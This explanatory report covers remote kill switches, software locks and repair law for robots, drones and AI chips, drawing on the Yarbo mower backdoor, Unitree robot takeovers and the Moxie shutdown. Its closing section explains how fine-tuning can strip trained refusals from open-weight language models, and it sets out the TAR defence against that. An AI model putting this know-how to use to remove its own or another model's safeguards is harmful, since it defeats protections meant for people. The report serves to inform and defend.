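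The channel gave complete control of the robot's computer, including the power to disable the robot. Makris disclosed the flaw through the hackers' group AHA!, and its advisory, *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), explains that two other flaws made it worse. All the robots shared a password, and an outsider could find out where particular robots were. Together, the three flaws exposed the whole fleet. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of the robots. For a demonstration, Hollister lay down in front of a mower in California with its blades off, and Makris, in Germany, drove it onto his chest.

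Makris also claimed that a remote command could release the mower's red emergency stop after someone had pressed it. Hollister doesn't describe a test of this. If it is true, Yarbo's emergency stop lacked the protection of a hard-wired circuit, and anyone who could reach the robot over the internet could have endangered a person clearing grass from the blades.

If owners changed the password, the next update changed it back, and if they deleted the remote-access files, the robot restored them. Yarbo (2026) said it had designed the restoring mechanism to protect critical files from accidental deletion or damage. That is plausible, and most owners would welcome such protection, but the mechanism also prevented them from removing the remote access. Yarbo had earlier assured Makris that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control".

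Yarbo first proposed to keep remote access for authorised staff, with the user's permission and a log of each session. It soon went further, and co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann promised that there should be "no remote backdoor unless the user decides to opt-in" (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). Only owners who wanted help would install a remote connection, and it would be temporary.

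Yarbo (2026) then announced that it had disabled the old connection paths and revoked the shared credentials. In a later update, Yarbo declared the key security improvements complete but did not mention the promised opt-in, so it is unclear whether any new remote access is limited to the robots of owners who asked for it.

Owners may find it hard to check for the remote channel themselves. Kohlmann told Hollister that each robot would get its own password for full access, and that Yarbo wouldn't give it to the owner. Unique passwords are a good defence against outsiders, since one stolen password no longer opens every robot, but withholding them prevents owners from looking for the channel. Kohlmann said the company was in touch with Makris, who might be able to validate the changes. Using an independent examiner is reasonable when a company wants to keep its robots locked and its customers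 have good reason to distrust it.

### Two robot dogs with guns

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells robot dogs. In July 2022 a video of one with a submachine gun on its back alarmed many people. Slashdot's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch For Submachine Gun-Wielding Robot Dog*, a repost of a Motherboard report, describes how a hacker known as d0tslash soon found a remote cut-off built into the robots. Some came with a remote control for it. The cut-off accepted signals from anyone, so an outsider could make the robot seize up and fall over. OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-2675* (2022) confirms that an attacker within normal radio range could exploit the flaw in the Go 1 model, and lists no fix from the manufacturer.

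The flaw was welcome to anyone facing the gun, and d0tslash announced it as "good news". Anyone present can also use an emergency stop, but they have to stand next to the robot to press the button, where others can see them and ask why they did it. A stranger who disables the robot by radio may be out of sight, and may not know that it is on a staircase or carrying something heavy.

A secret code would keep strangers from using the cut-off, including bystanders in danger. For most robots the better combination is probably a visible button that anyone can press and a radio cut-off that only authorised people can use. An armed robot is the exception, because nobody should have to walk up to it to turn it off. The short range of Unitree's cut-off also limits the harm an outsider can do with it, whereas whoever got into Yarbo's system could reach thousands of mowers from anywhere.

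A year earlier, in February 2021, the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let people steer it around a gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the stunt, and its terms of sale forbade using Spot to harm or intimidate people. MSCHF claimed the company had offered it two more robots for free if it took the gun off. It also told viewers that if its Spot stopped working, they should know Boston Dynamics had an override in every one. The event went ahead, so if the company had an override, it didn't use it to prevent the show.

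Persuasion and contract terms were a proportionate response to paintballs, but someone who mounts a real gun on a robot won't worry much about breaching the terms of sale. A disabling command might not work either, because the manufacturer would first have to learn about the gun, and the buyer could keep the robot offline. An expiring permit would eventually stop that robot, but it would also make every other buyer's robot depend on the company's servers. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk of customers doing so.

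### When the company closes

In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of a talking robot for children called Moxie, told customers that it was closing and that their robots would probably stop working within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) noted that parents had lost several hundred dollars and had to explain to their children that a beloved companion was, in effect, dying.

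According to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*, a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute, and Moxie could not function without the company's servers. The robots would stop working even though nobody had decided to disable them. The company would make no repairs and generally give no refunds, and parents still paying in instalments would have to contact their lender. The terms of service allowed the company to end the service at any time without notice, so customers had in principle accepted all this when they bought the robot.

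In the FAQ, the company also told owners that Moxie could not be kept running without the server, whose functions "cannot be replicated locally". Within weeks, it released a program that replicated some of them. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* describes the program, OpenMoxie, as a server application that would run the robot's basic functions from a computer in the owner's home and that volunteers could extend. The earlier answer may have been true of the full service, or it may have reflected what the staff then thought they could finish.

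Owners had to install a final update from Embodied before they could use the new program. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company warned that its servers would close by 30 January and that robots without the update and the new program would then stop working. It offered no technical support or warranty and referred questions to an online forum.

This outcome was much better for owners than robots that no longer worked, but it depended on staff who were willing to do this work while their company was dissolving. If Embodied had closed its servers on the day the money ran out, owners would have had neither the update nor the program. A family whose Moxie spent that January in a box may have lost the use of it anyway. The European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that manufacturers deposit their source code with an independent body would have reduced this dependence on goodwill. The deposit would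 have to include whatever the robot needs to accept a different server, or the code would be of little use to the owner.

### The case for remote disabling

The most familiar argument for remote disabling is that a stolen machine is worth much less if it won't run, although a thief can still sell the parts. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely.

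But the manufacturer doesn't need to hold this power to deal with theft. California's 2014 law against smartphone theft required manufacturers to provide a way to disable a stolen phone, and it let the rightful owner turn the feature off. The daughter could disable her father's stolen robot through her own account, and the manufacturer would only have to relay her command.

Recalls and dangerous faults are better reasons to let the manufacturer disable a product remotely, because the manufacturer often learns of a danger first and some owners never respond to a recall. In December 2016 Samsung announced an update that would stop Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States from charging. Samsung had recalled the phones after some caught fire, and more than 93% had been returned, but the rest were still in use. The mobile operator Verizon at first declined to pass the update on, arguing that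 people with no other phone might be unable to call for help in an emergency during the holidays.

Both companies had a point, and the problem would be harder with a care robot. A robot whose battery might catch fire shouldn't stay in the father's bedroom, but if it stops without warning, he may have no way to get up. The manufacturer could start by blocking charging and heavy lifts, alerting the daughter and arranging a replacement, and shut the robot down completely only if the danger is immediate. The safety benefit of remote disabling therefore depends partly on what the company does for the person who relied on the robot.

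The case for remote disabling is strongest for captured weapons, because the person holding the weapon has no claim to it and the harm from leaving it on could be enormous. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, a 2014 article in Scientific American, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed building kill switches into heavy weapons. Islamic State fighters had captured equipment that the United States had supplied to Iraq's army. Zittrain argued that if a phone's owner can disable it after a theft, something similar ought to be possible for a tank.

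The practical objections are also most serious for weapons. An enemy who found out how to send the command could disable an army's tanks during a battle. An expiring permit would avoid this danger, but soldiers cut off from their own side would lose their weapons when they most needed them. A foreign government may also refuse to buy a tank for fear that the supplier will turn it off. The same fear arises in the court dispute over Anthropic's control of its AI model Claude in military systems.

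### The case against

Zittrain advocates kill switches, although his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet* warned against "tethered appliances", products that their makers can change after the sale. Once a company has this power, others can demand that it use it. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite-television company EchoStar to disable recorders already in customers' homes because they infringed a TiVo patent. An appeal court suspended the order, but the case showed that a court can use a manufacturer's server to reach products in people's homes. Without such a server, TiVo would probably have had to settle for money.

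In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof writes about the injuries that remote interference can cause. A company that disables a car, an alarm or a medical implant can hurt somebody, much as if it had sold a defective one. Car lenders were already disabling vehicles in 2014, when the New York Times reported on a mother in Las Vegas who couldn't drive her feverish daughter to the emergency room because her lender had disabled her van when she was three days behind on her payments.

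Crootof argues that American contract and tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, shield companies from paying for such harm. Suppose the care robot's maker disables it over a missed payment, and the father falls while trying to get out of bed alone. If the daughter sues, the contract she accepted may exclude or limit damages. If she relies on the implied warranty that goods are fit for use, the company can reply that the robot had no defect and that the company only withdrew a service. The company can also argue that it wronged nobody because it warned her of this possibility in the contract. Crootof also expects judges to apply negligence and product liability law narrowly. She proposes reforms in contract and tort law that would make companies liable more often.

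This seems right for a solvent company that chooses to disable a machine. If it had to pay for the father's broken hip, it would probably phone the daughter before disabling the machine. Liability helps less with the other failures. Embodied had no money for refunds, so a right to damages would have been worth little to Moxie's owners. And if an intruder disables 10,000 robots at once, the claims might bankrupt the manufacturer before it had paid most of them. The design therefore has to limit the harm a remote disable can do, for example by capping how many machines one command can reach.

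### The same dispute over AI chips

Governments and manufacturers are having much the same argument about the chips used to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers get some of them there anyway. Officials trying to enforce the restrictions have reason to want smuggled chips disabled, as they would a captured tank, but a chip that Washington can disable is a poor investment for a foreign buyer.

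In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which said that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He mainly argued that a single control built into the hardware would sooner or later fall into the wrong hands, and that customers could do nothing about it. He accepted features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and under the user's control. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but Yarbo's mowers suggest that the security argument is sound.

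The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that some have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report. The Act doesn't call for a kill switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track the chips: inspectors could visit the facilities, companies could attest where their chips are, or the chips could send signals that reveal their location.

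PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, adds that holders of export licences would have to report promptly if someone had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip. The aim is tamper evidence, since the chip would keep working but the government would find out. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce require further security mechanisms after an assessment. These could conceivably include a disabling feature, such as a permit that the chip can renew only in an approved country. Location tracking would provide much of what such a permit needs.

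The industry has objected even to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America, which takes this account from MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Standard reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to maintain.

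The bill has had little trouble in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

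## Locks on the machine's software, and the law on opening them

A manufacturer can disable a machine remotely only while the machine runs software that carries out the command. Harishankar revived his vacuum by getting into its software and undoing what the command had done. Many manufacturers prevent such changes by building machines that run only software the manufacturer has signed. These locks keep out owners as well as intruders, and the law often treats both uses alike.

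### How a machine checks its software

Engineers call the technique verified start-up, or secure boot. The manufacturer's signing key is mathematically linked to a public key built into every machine. To sign a program, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the program changes, and uses the signing key to turn the hash into a signature. The machine computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The public key can only check signatures, so an intruder who copies it from the machine can't use it to sign programs.

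When the daughter turns on her father's care robot, the main chip starts a small program that the chip's maker wrote into permanent memory. This program checks the loader against a public key that the robot's manufacturer fixed in the chip by burning out tiny fuses. The loader then checks the operating system, which checks the control software that moves the arms. If the daughter has changed the lifting limit in the control software from 120 to 140 kilograms, the software's hash no longer matches its signature, and the robot stays in a repair mode until someone reinstalls genuine software.

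The lock covers only what the manufacturer includes in these checks. If the lifting limit is in a settings file that no program checks, the daughter can edit the file and the robot will start as usual. The checks happen at start-up, so an intruder who finds a flaw in the genuine software may still be able to change it while it runs. A valid signature shows who approved a program but doesn't guarantee that the program is safe. Yarbo's hidden support channel would have passed the checks because it came from the manufacturer.

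Old versions of the software need a separate check because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 7 of a robot's software fixes a flaw that let strangers move the arms. An intruder who can't forge a signature could still reinstall version 6 and use the flaw. To prevent this, the machine has a counter that can only go up. Installing version 7 raises the counter to 7, and the machine then rejects anything older.

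This bar on old versions means that the daughter can't go back to version 7 if version 8 removes a feature she paid for or makes the robot clumsier. Manufacturers could avoid most of this harm by raising the counter only when an update fixes a serious security flaw, so that owners could undo the other updates.

### Proving to someone else what is running

Verified start-up acts inside the machine. Attestation lets a person or a server elsewhere find out what software the machine has started. A security chip holds a number R, which returns to zero whenever the machine restarts. Before each program runs, the chip updates R by the rule

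R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they started. Software can add to R but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the trace of its own start.

If a home-care agency wants to check the robot before sending a nurse, its server sends the robot a random number. The chip signs that number together with R, using a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the agency compares R with the values for software it accepts. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old answer.

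Attestation lets others detect the daughter's changes remotely, but doesn't prevent her from making them. An agency is sensible to keep its nurses away from a robot with unknown software, but a manufacturer could use the same report to refuse her spare parts. Attestation could also help her. An independent examiner could review a version of the software and publish its value of R, and owners could then check that their own robots run that version. Something like this could have helped Yarbo's customers.

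The chip's signed reports can be trusted only if the owner cannot extract its secret key, because anyone with the key can sign a false report. Even a tamper-evident design therefore needs a small tamper-resistant part.

### When the attacker holds the machine

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for components that store and use secret keys, has four levels. These cover tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-responding designs. Tamper-responding designs detect an intrusion and act on it, usually by erasing their keys.

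| Level | Main physical protection | Effect of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | The standard requires no trace or reaction |
| 2 | Opaque casing with seals or coatings that show damage, or with locks | Leaves visible signs |
| 3 | Stronger casing, and sensors on any covers or doors that open | Opening a cover erases the keys |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole component, and protection against abnormal voltage, temperature and deliberately caused faults | Breaking in from any side erases the keys |

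The level applies only to the component that holds the keys, which may be a single chip, and not to the robot's brakes or its AI. A higher level isn't always better, because a false alarm can erase the keys. A bank loses little if this happens, since it can keep spare copies in another building. But if the care robot erased its keys after toppling over, the father might have to stay in bed until a technician came. The seals of level 2 are useful only if somebody looks at them.

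Recent research suggests that manufacturers can't rely on these protections to stop a skilled person who has the device in hand. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered a prize for extracting a secret from the RP2350, an inexpensive chip that supports verified start-up. In January 2025 the company announced four winning entries, all requiring physical access to the chip. A revised version of the chip fixed several of the flaws that summer.

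Much more expensive chips have failed too. In October 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, two projects involving researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted attestation keys from server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. TEE.fail showed that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which makes it harder to monitor smuggled chips through their own reports. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that they had never designed these protections to withstand physical attacks.

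That position is defensible for a guarded data centre, but a household robot spends years in the home of the person the lock may be meant to stop. Most owners will lack the skill and time to break the lock, but some determined ones will succeed. Their success matters more if breaking into one robot makes it easier to break into others, as it does when the whole fleet shares a key.

### The locks on Unitree's humanoids

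*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the G1, a humanoid from Unitree, the company whose robot dogs had the radio cut-off. Unitree had protected the robot's configuration files with two layers of its own encryption. The encryption failed because it used fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt them without the robot. Encryption keeps people from reading data, but a manufacturer that also wants the machine to detect changes to the data needs a signature.

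Mayoral-Vilches also recorded the G1 sending sound, images and motor data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. He works for Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security, and his talk of "trojan horses" is stronger than necessary. But buyers would surely want to know about the data, and encrypting a robot's configuration makes transfers like these harder for them to discover.

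In September 2025, Andreas Makris, who later exposed Yarbo's hidden channel, and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that several Unitree models used the same secret keys for setting up their wireless connection. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take over one robot, which could then take over others nearby.

According to the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu's talk for the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, he and two colleagues could gain complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. They also unlocked advanced movements that Unitree had disabled on consumer models such as the G1 AIR, which an ordinary buyer presumably couldn't have done. If the abstract is accurate, owners would be better off without Unitree's locks, which kept customers from using everything their robots could do but didn't stop strangers from taking the robots over.

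### Locks that owners can open

Verified start-up can accept keys from the owner as well as the manufacturer. When Microsoft required it on new Windows 8 computers in 2012, it told makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn the check off or replace the keys. On tablets with ARM chips, makers had to prevent owners from doing either. With Windows 10, Microsoft let PC manufacturers decide whether owners could turn the check off, but many PCs still let owners add a key.

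To do this, the owner opens the set-up menu at the PC, adds her own public key, and then signs the software she wants to run. The PC still rejects software altered by an intruder, who has neither her signing key nor the manufacturer's. She now has to keep her signing key safe and sign each update to her own software, which the manufacturer used to do. If she approves something harmful, the PC will run it. Someone left alone with the PC for a few minutes could also add a key, so she should put a password on the menu.

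The owner of a Google Pixel phone can unlock its software by permitting unlocking in the settings, connecting the phone to a computer and confirming her choice on the phone. The phone then erases all her data and displays a warning whenever it starts. Erasing the data prevents a thief from unlocking the phone to read her messages. The warning protects a later buyer, who might otherwise unknowingly get a phone with spying software on it. After unlocking the phone, the owner can enrol her own key and lock it again, and it then starts with a milder warning.

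An owner who leaves her phone unlocked loses the protection of verified start-up, and some banking apps, which use attestation, won't run on it. On Samsung phones, installing unofficial software also burns out a fuse, which permanently disables features such as Samsung's mobile payments, even if the owner later reinstalls the original software. The burnt fuse is a very reliable record of tampering, but losing those features is a heavy penalty for someone who only wanted to try something out.

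These procedures only partly suit robots. With an unlocked phone, the owner usually risks losing data or money at worst, so erasing the data and warning whoever turns it on covers most of the risk. An unlocked care robot could injure the father's nurse, who never sees the start-up screen, so she would need a warning on the robot's body, perhaps a coloured light. Erasing the data might make the robot more dangerous if the data includes the father's weight and a note about his bad hip. Requiring the owner to be physically present is still worth copying, because it prevents an intruder from unlocking 10,000 robots over the internet.

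### Section 1201 of the US copyright act

An owner who can open a software lock may not be legally allowed to. In 1998 the US Congress added section 1201 to the copyright act, mainly to stop people from copying films and music. The section prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A robot's software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to a robot's lock even if the owner copies nothing. A separate provision prohibits supplying others with tools or services for circumvention.

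Sony used this law against a robot owner in 2001. A hobbyist known as AiboPet had published software that added new tricks to Sony's robot dog, Aibo, and Sony demanded that he take it down. Other owners protested, and Sony relented. Courts have since disagreed about how far the ban reaches. In a 2004 case about garage-door openers, the appeal court for the Federal Circuit required a connection between breaking the lock and infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010.

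The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) lists the permanent exceptions to Section 1201. They allow some reverse-engineering to make programs work together, some encryption research and some security testing. Another exception covers certain acts to prevent the collection of personal information, but the statute limits it to information about a person's online activities. It may not help someone in Harishankar's position, because a map of a living room may not count.

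Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 rule, petitioners must produce evidence that the ban is harming lawful uses or is likely to. One of the three-year exemptions granted in October 2024 allows people to break the lock on a device designed mainly for consumers when this is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair it. Repair means restoring the device to its original specifications, or to changes authorised for it. The daughter could therefore break the lock to fix a jammed arm. She couldn't rely on this exemption to raise the lifting limit, and it might not cover undoing an unwanted update, since the update could itself be an authorised change.

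The exemption for cars, tractors and boats is wider and includes lawful modification. This is probably because the Copyright Office decides on the evidence that petitioners bring, and drivers and farmers have organised to bring it while owners of household robots haven't. Safety doesn't explain the difference, since a badly modified car can kill strangers.

In its 2024 recommendation, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, the U.S. Copyright Office considered a proposal to exempt the repair of commercial and industrial equipment from section 1201. The resulting exemption covers equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines, but not industrial robots. Another proposal would have protected researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The office rejected it because the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' terms of use and suspended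 accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

An exemption also leaves the owner to open the lock herself. The manufacturer doesn't have to give her a key, and selling her the tools is still banned, so she can't use the exemption if the lock is well made.

For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office has reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend extending all but one of the existing exemptions to October 2030 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for medical device repair met substantial opposition and now has to go through the full procedure, as one of ten classes open to comment. Supporters' first submissions are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

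That dispute could affect the care robot, because machines that lift patients are often medical devices. The exemption dates from 2021 and lets repairers past locks on things such as error logs and configuration files, according to an article on the trade site DOTmed by a lawyer for an association of equipment servicers. Manufacturers have long argued that outside repairers endanger patients. The US Food and Drug Administration looked into this in 2018 and didn't find enough evidence to conclude that the problem was widespread. It added that many independent firms did safe, good-quality work.

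### The EU's rule on software that blocks repair

European law, as written, goes further because it restricts the lock itself. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) requires manufacturers of certain consumer goods to repair them on request after the seller's liability has ended, for free or at a reasonable price. Manufacturers also may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it. The directive's preamble lists intellectual property protection as one such factor. A manufacturer can't refuse a repair just because someone else has repaired the product before. False claims that independent repair creates safety risks could count as an unfair commercial practice.

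The EU's duty to repair and its ban on obstructive software have applied since 31 July 2026, but very likely not to robots. They cover only goods for which a law listed in the directive's Annex II sets repairability requirements, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)155* (2024). The list includes washing machines, refrigerators and mobile phones, but has no entry for robots as such.

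The annex lists the EU's rules on vacuum cleaners, but the existing rules exclude robot vacuums, according to the European Commission's *Vacuum cleaners*. Right to Repair Europe's *Current State of EU Right to Repair* (2024) pointed out that the rules also set no requirements for repairability, so the duty didn't yet apply to any vacuum cleaners. The campaign group expected new requirements in the second half of 2025 at the earliest. When the directive took effect, the European Commission's *Right to repair* (2026) named vacuum cleaners among the products that would benefit, which may now be true of ordinary ones. An early draft of the replacement rules, the European Commission's *Ecodesign requirements for vacuum cleaners* (2023), considered limits on the power that robot vacuums use on standby or for maintenance, which would save electricity but not make the robots easier to repair.

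The European Commission can add products to the list. *Commission Delegated Directive amending Annex II to Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2026), adopted in January 2026, adds domestic space heaters. But the Commission can add a product only if a law already sets repairability requirements for it. Somebody would have to write such a law for household robots, deciding which parts should be replaceable and how long the manufacturer must supply them. Directive (EU) 2024/1799 covers only repair, so the owner of a listed robot would still gain no right to change how it behaves.

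### The Machinery Regulation's duty to protect software

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting its safety requirements and to protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs for safe operation. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to its configuration.

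The control system has to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Another clause affects owners directly, because it rules out changes to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether operators make them or the machine does as it learns. If lifting more than 120 kilograms might break the care robot's arm, for example, the manufacturer has to keep the daughter from raising the limit.

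These requirements combine tamper resistance for safety-critical software with tamper evidence. They don't oblige the manufacturer to lock everything else, such as the robot's voice or the server it connects to, and they don't reserve the signing key for the manufacturer. The machine records "legitimate" interventions, so some are presumably allowed, and an independent repairer with proper authorisation could make them.

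The machine must keep a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. The clause gives the daughter no right to read it. If an update changed how the robot lifts and her father then fell, the most relevant record might be on the robot in his flat, but she would have to persuade someone else to ask for it.

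The regulation may not cover the care robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, which almost certainly rules out robot vacuums. It probably covers robot mowers like Yarbo's, because the Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive, which had a similar exclusion, counted garden equipment as machinery. A robot that lifts people could be a medical device, and EU medical device law applies the machinery requirements to such products where those requirements are more specific than its own.

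In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine-tool makers and other industry groups asked to postpone the regulation's software provisions to 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, begin. They complained of unclear requirements and missing standards. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports their estimate that compliance costs more than a million euros for each basic machine design. According to the same source, the European Trade Union Confederation replied that protection against hazards from remote access wasn't a new idea, and that companies that had done nothing so far would do nothing with the extra time either.

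The complaint about standards has some merit. The relevant standard, prEN 50742, is supposed to explain how to design the logging and evidence collection, but it was still a draft in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026). In August 2026, EUROGIP still gave 20 January 2027 as the date for the regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements for high-risk AI that the AI Act no longer applies to machinery.

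### Drones that have to identify themselves

The clearest legal duty to lock a machine against its owner concerns drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and the position of the controller or take-off point while they fly. People nearby can pick up this signal, called Remote ID, and the police can find out from the FAA who registered the drone.

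US rules require an interlock for drones with built-in Remote ID, though Remote ID doesn't itself stop a drone. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, the drone must test its Remote ID equipment before take-off and must not be able to take off if the equipment isn't working. The design must also reduce people's ability to tamper with Remote ID.

To meet that requirement, the standards body ASTM proposed hiding certain items from the user. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the FAA decided that this wasn't enough. It added that the system must protect the broadcast from being altered or disabled "by any person", and must make both physical and functional changes harder. The FAA plainly had owners in mind, among others, since hardly anyone else has a reason to disable a drone's broadcast.

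This lock is easier to justify than most because it protects people on the ground and in other aircraft, who never agreed to the owner's choices. It is also narrow, since the FAA didn't require manufacturers to lock the rest of the drone or build in limits on where it can fly. DJI, the largest drone maker, had blocked flights near airports and other sensitive places, but in January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. Hobbyists who build their own drones don't have to include Remote ID, but to fly outside specially approved areas they generally have to attach a separate broadcasting module, which must also resist tampering.

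### When a repair needs the manufacturer's key

A duty to lock and a right to repair can apply to the same part. Suppose the care robot's arm has a motor containing a chip with software that limits the motor's force. The motor fails, and an independent repairer replaces it with an identical one from a scrapped robot. Because the replacement has a different serial number, the control software keeps the arm from moving until the manufacturer uses its key to approve the part. Repairers call this parts pairing. A 2024 Oregon law restricts it for many consumer electronic products.

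The manufacturer could defend the pairing under the Machinery Regulation, because a counterfeit motor might exceed the force limit. If the repair directive covered the robot, the manufacturer would also argue that safety is a "legitimate and objective" reason to impede the repair. This is a fair argument for checking the motor, but a poor one for letting only the manufacturer check it. The manufacturer could supply repairers with a tool that tests whether the motor stays within the force limit, approves the motor and records the replacement. The safety software would stay protected, and the record would be the kind of evidence that the regulation requires. A manufacturer that refuses to supply such a tool, or charges a very high price for it, is probably protecting its repair business.

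Drones have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the Remote ID unit breaks, the drone can't take off, and the lock that keeps the owner from disabling the unit may also keep a repair shop from replacing it. The US exemption for consumer devices would probably allow the shop to break the lock, because the shop would be restoring the drone's original function. But a shop that advertised the service might still breach the ban on supplying circumvention services.

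A different tool won't help when the owner wants to change a safety limit. If the father's weight rises to 125 kilograms, his robot will stop lifting him although nothing is broken. The repair directive wouldn't give his daughter a right to raise the limit even if it covered robots, and the American repair exemption doesn't cover that change either. Where the Machinery Regulation applies, the manufacturer must prevent her from raising the limit if the change could be dangerous. She can ask the manufacturer to test the robot at the higher weight and issue an update, but none of these laws requires it to reply.

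## Behaviour limits trained into the AI model

The care robot's manufacturer can write the 120-kilogram limit into a signed file as a single number, but it can't do this with a rule such as "don't help anyone hurt the father", because nobody can list every order that would break it. Developers instead train the AI model to refuse such orders. The model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. At each training step, a program gives the model a batch of examples, compares its answers with the desired ones and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After enough examples of refusals, the model usually refuses orders that would break the rule.

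Retraining (fine-tuning) works the same way, so it can also undo the refusals. The signature check on the father's robot would reject a retrained model, but no lock prevents a hobbyist from retraining an open-weight model and putting it in a robot he built himself, so the limit has to survive retraining.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. A program then retrains a copy of it for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much of the safeguard is left. It adjusts the original model so that the next copy will hold up better, and repeats this hundreds of times. In symbols, the program looks for parameters θ that minimise

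λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

attack(θ) is the model's parameters after an attacker has retrained it, and E is the average over simulated attacks. D_TR is a set of texts on the forbidden subject. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a score on those texts that is lower when the retrained model is safer. D_retain is a set of harmless texts, and L_retain rises as the model's ordinary abilities decline. The weights λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each term counts, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

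Without the second part, the program could succeed by filling the model with random numbers, which would be safe and useless. Tamirisa and colleagues define it as

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²],

where x is a passage from the harmless texts and L_LM is the model's error in predicting the passage's next words. The function h gives the model's internal activity as it processes the passage, and θ₀ is the model before this training began. The squared term therefore penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from before.

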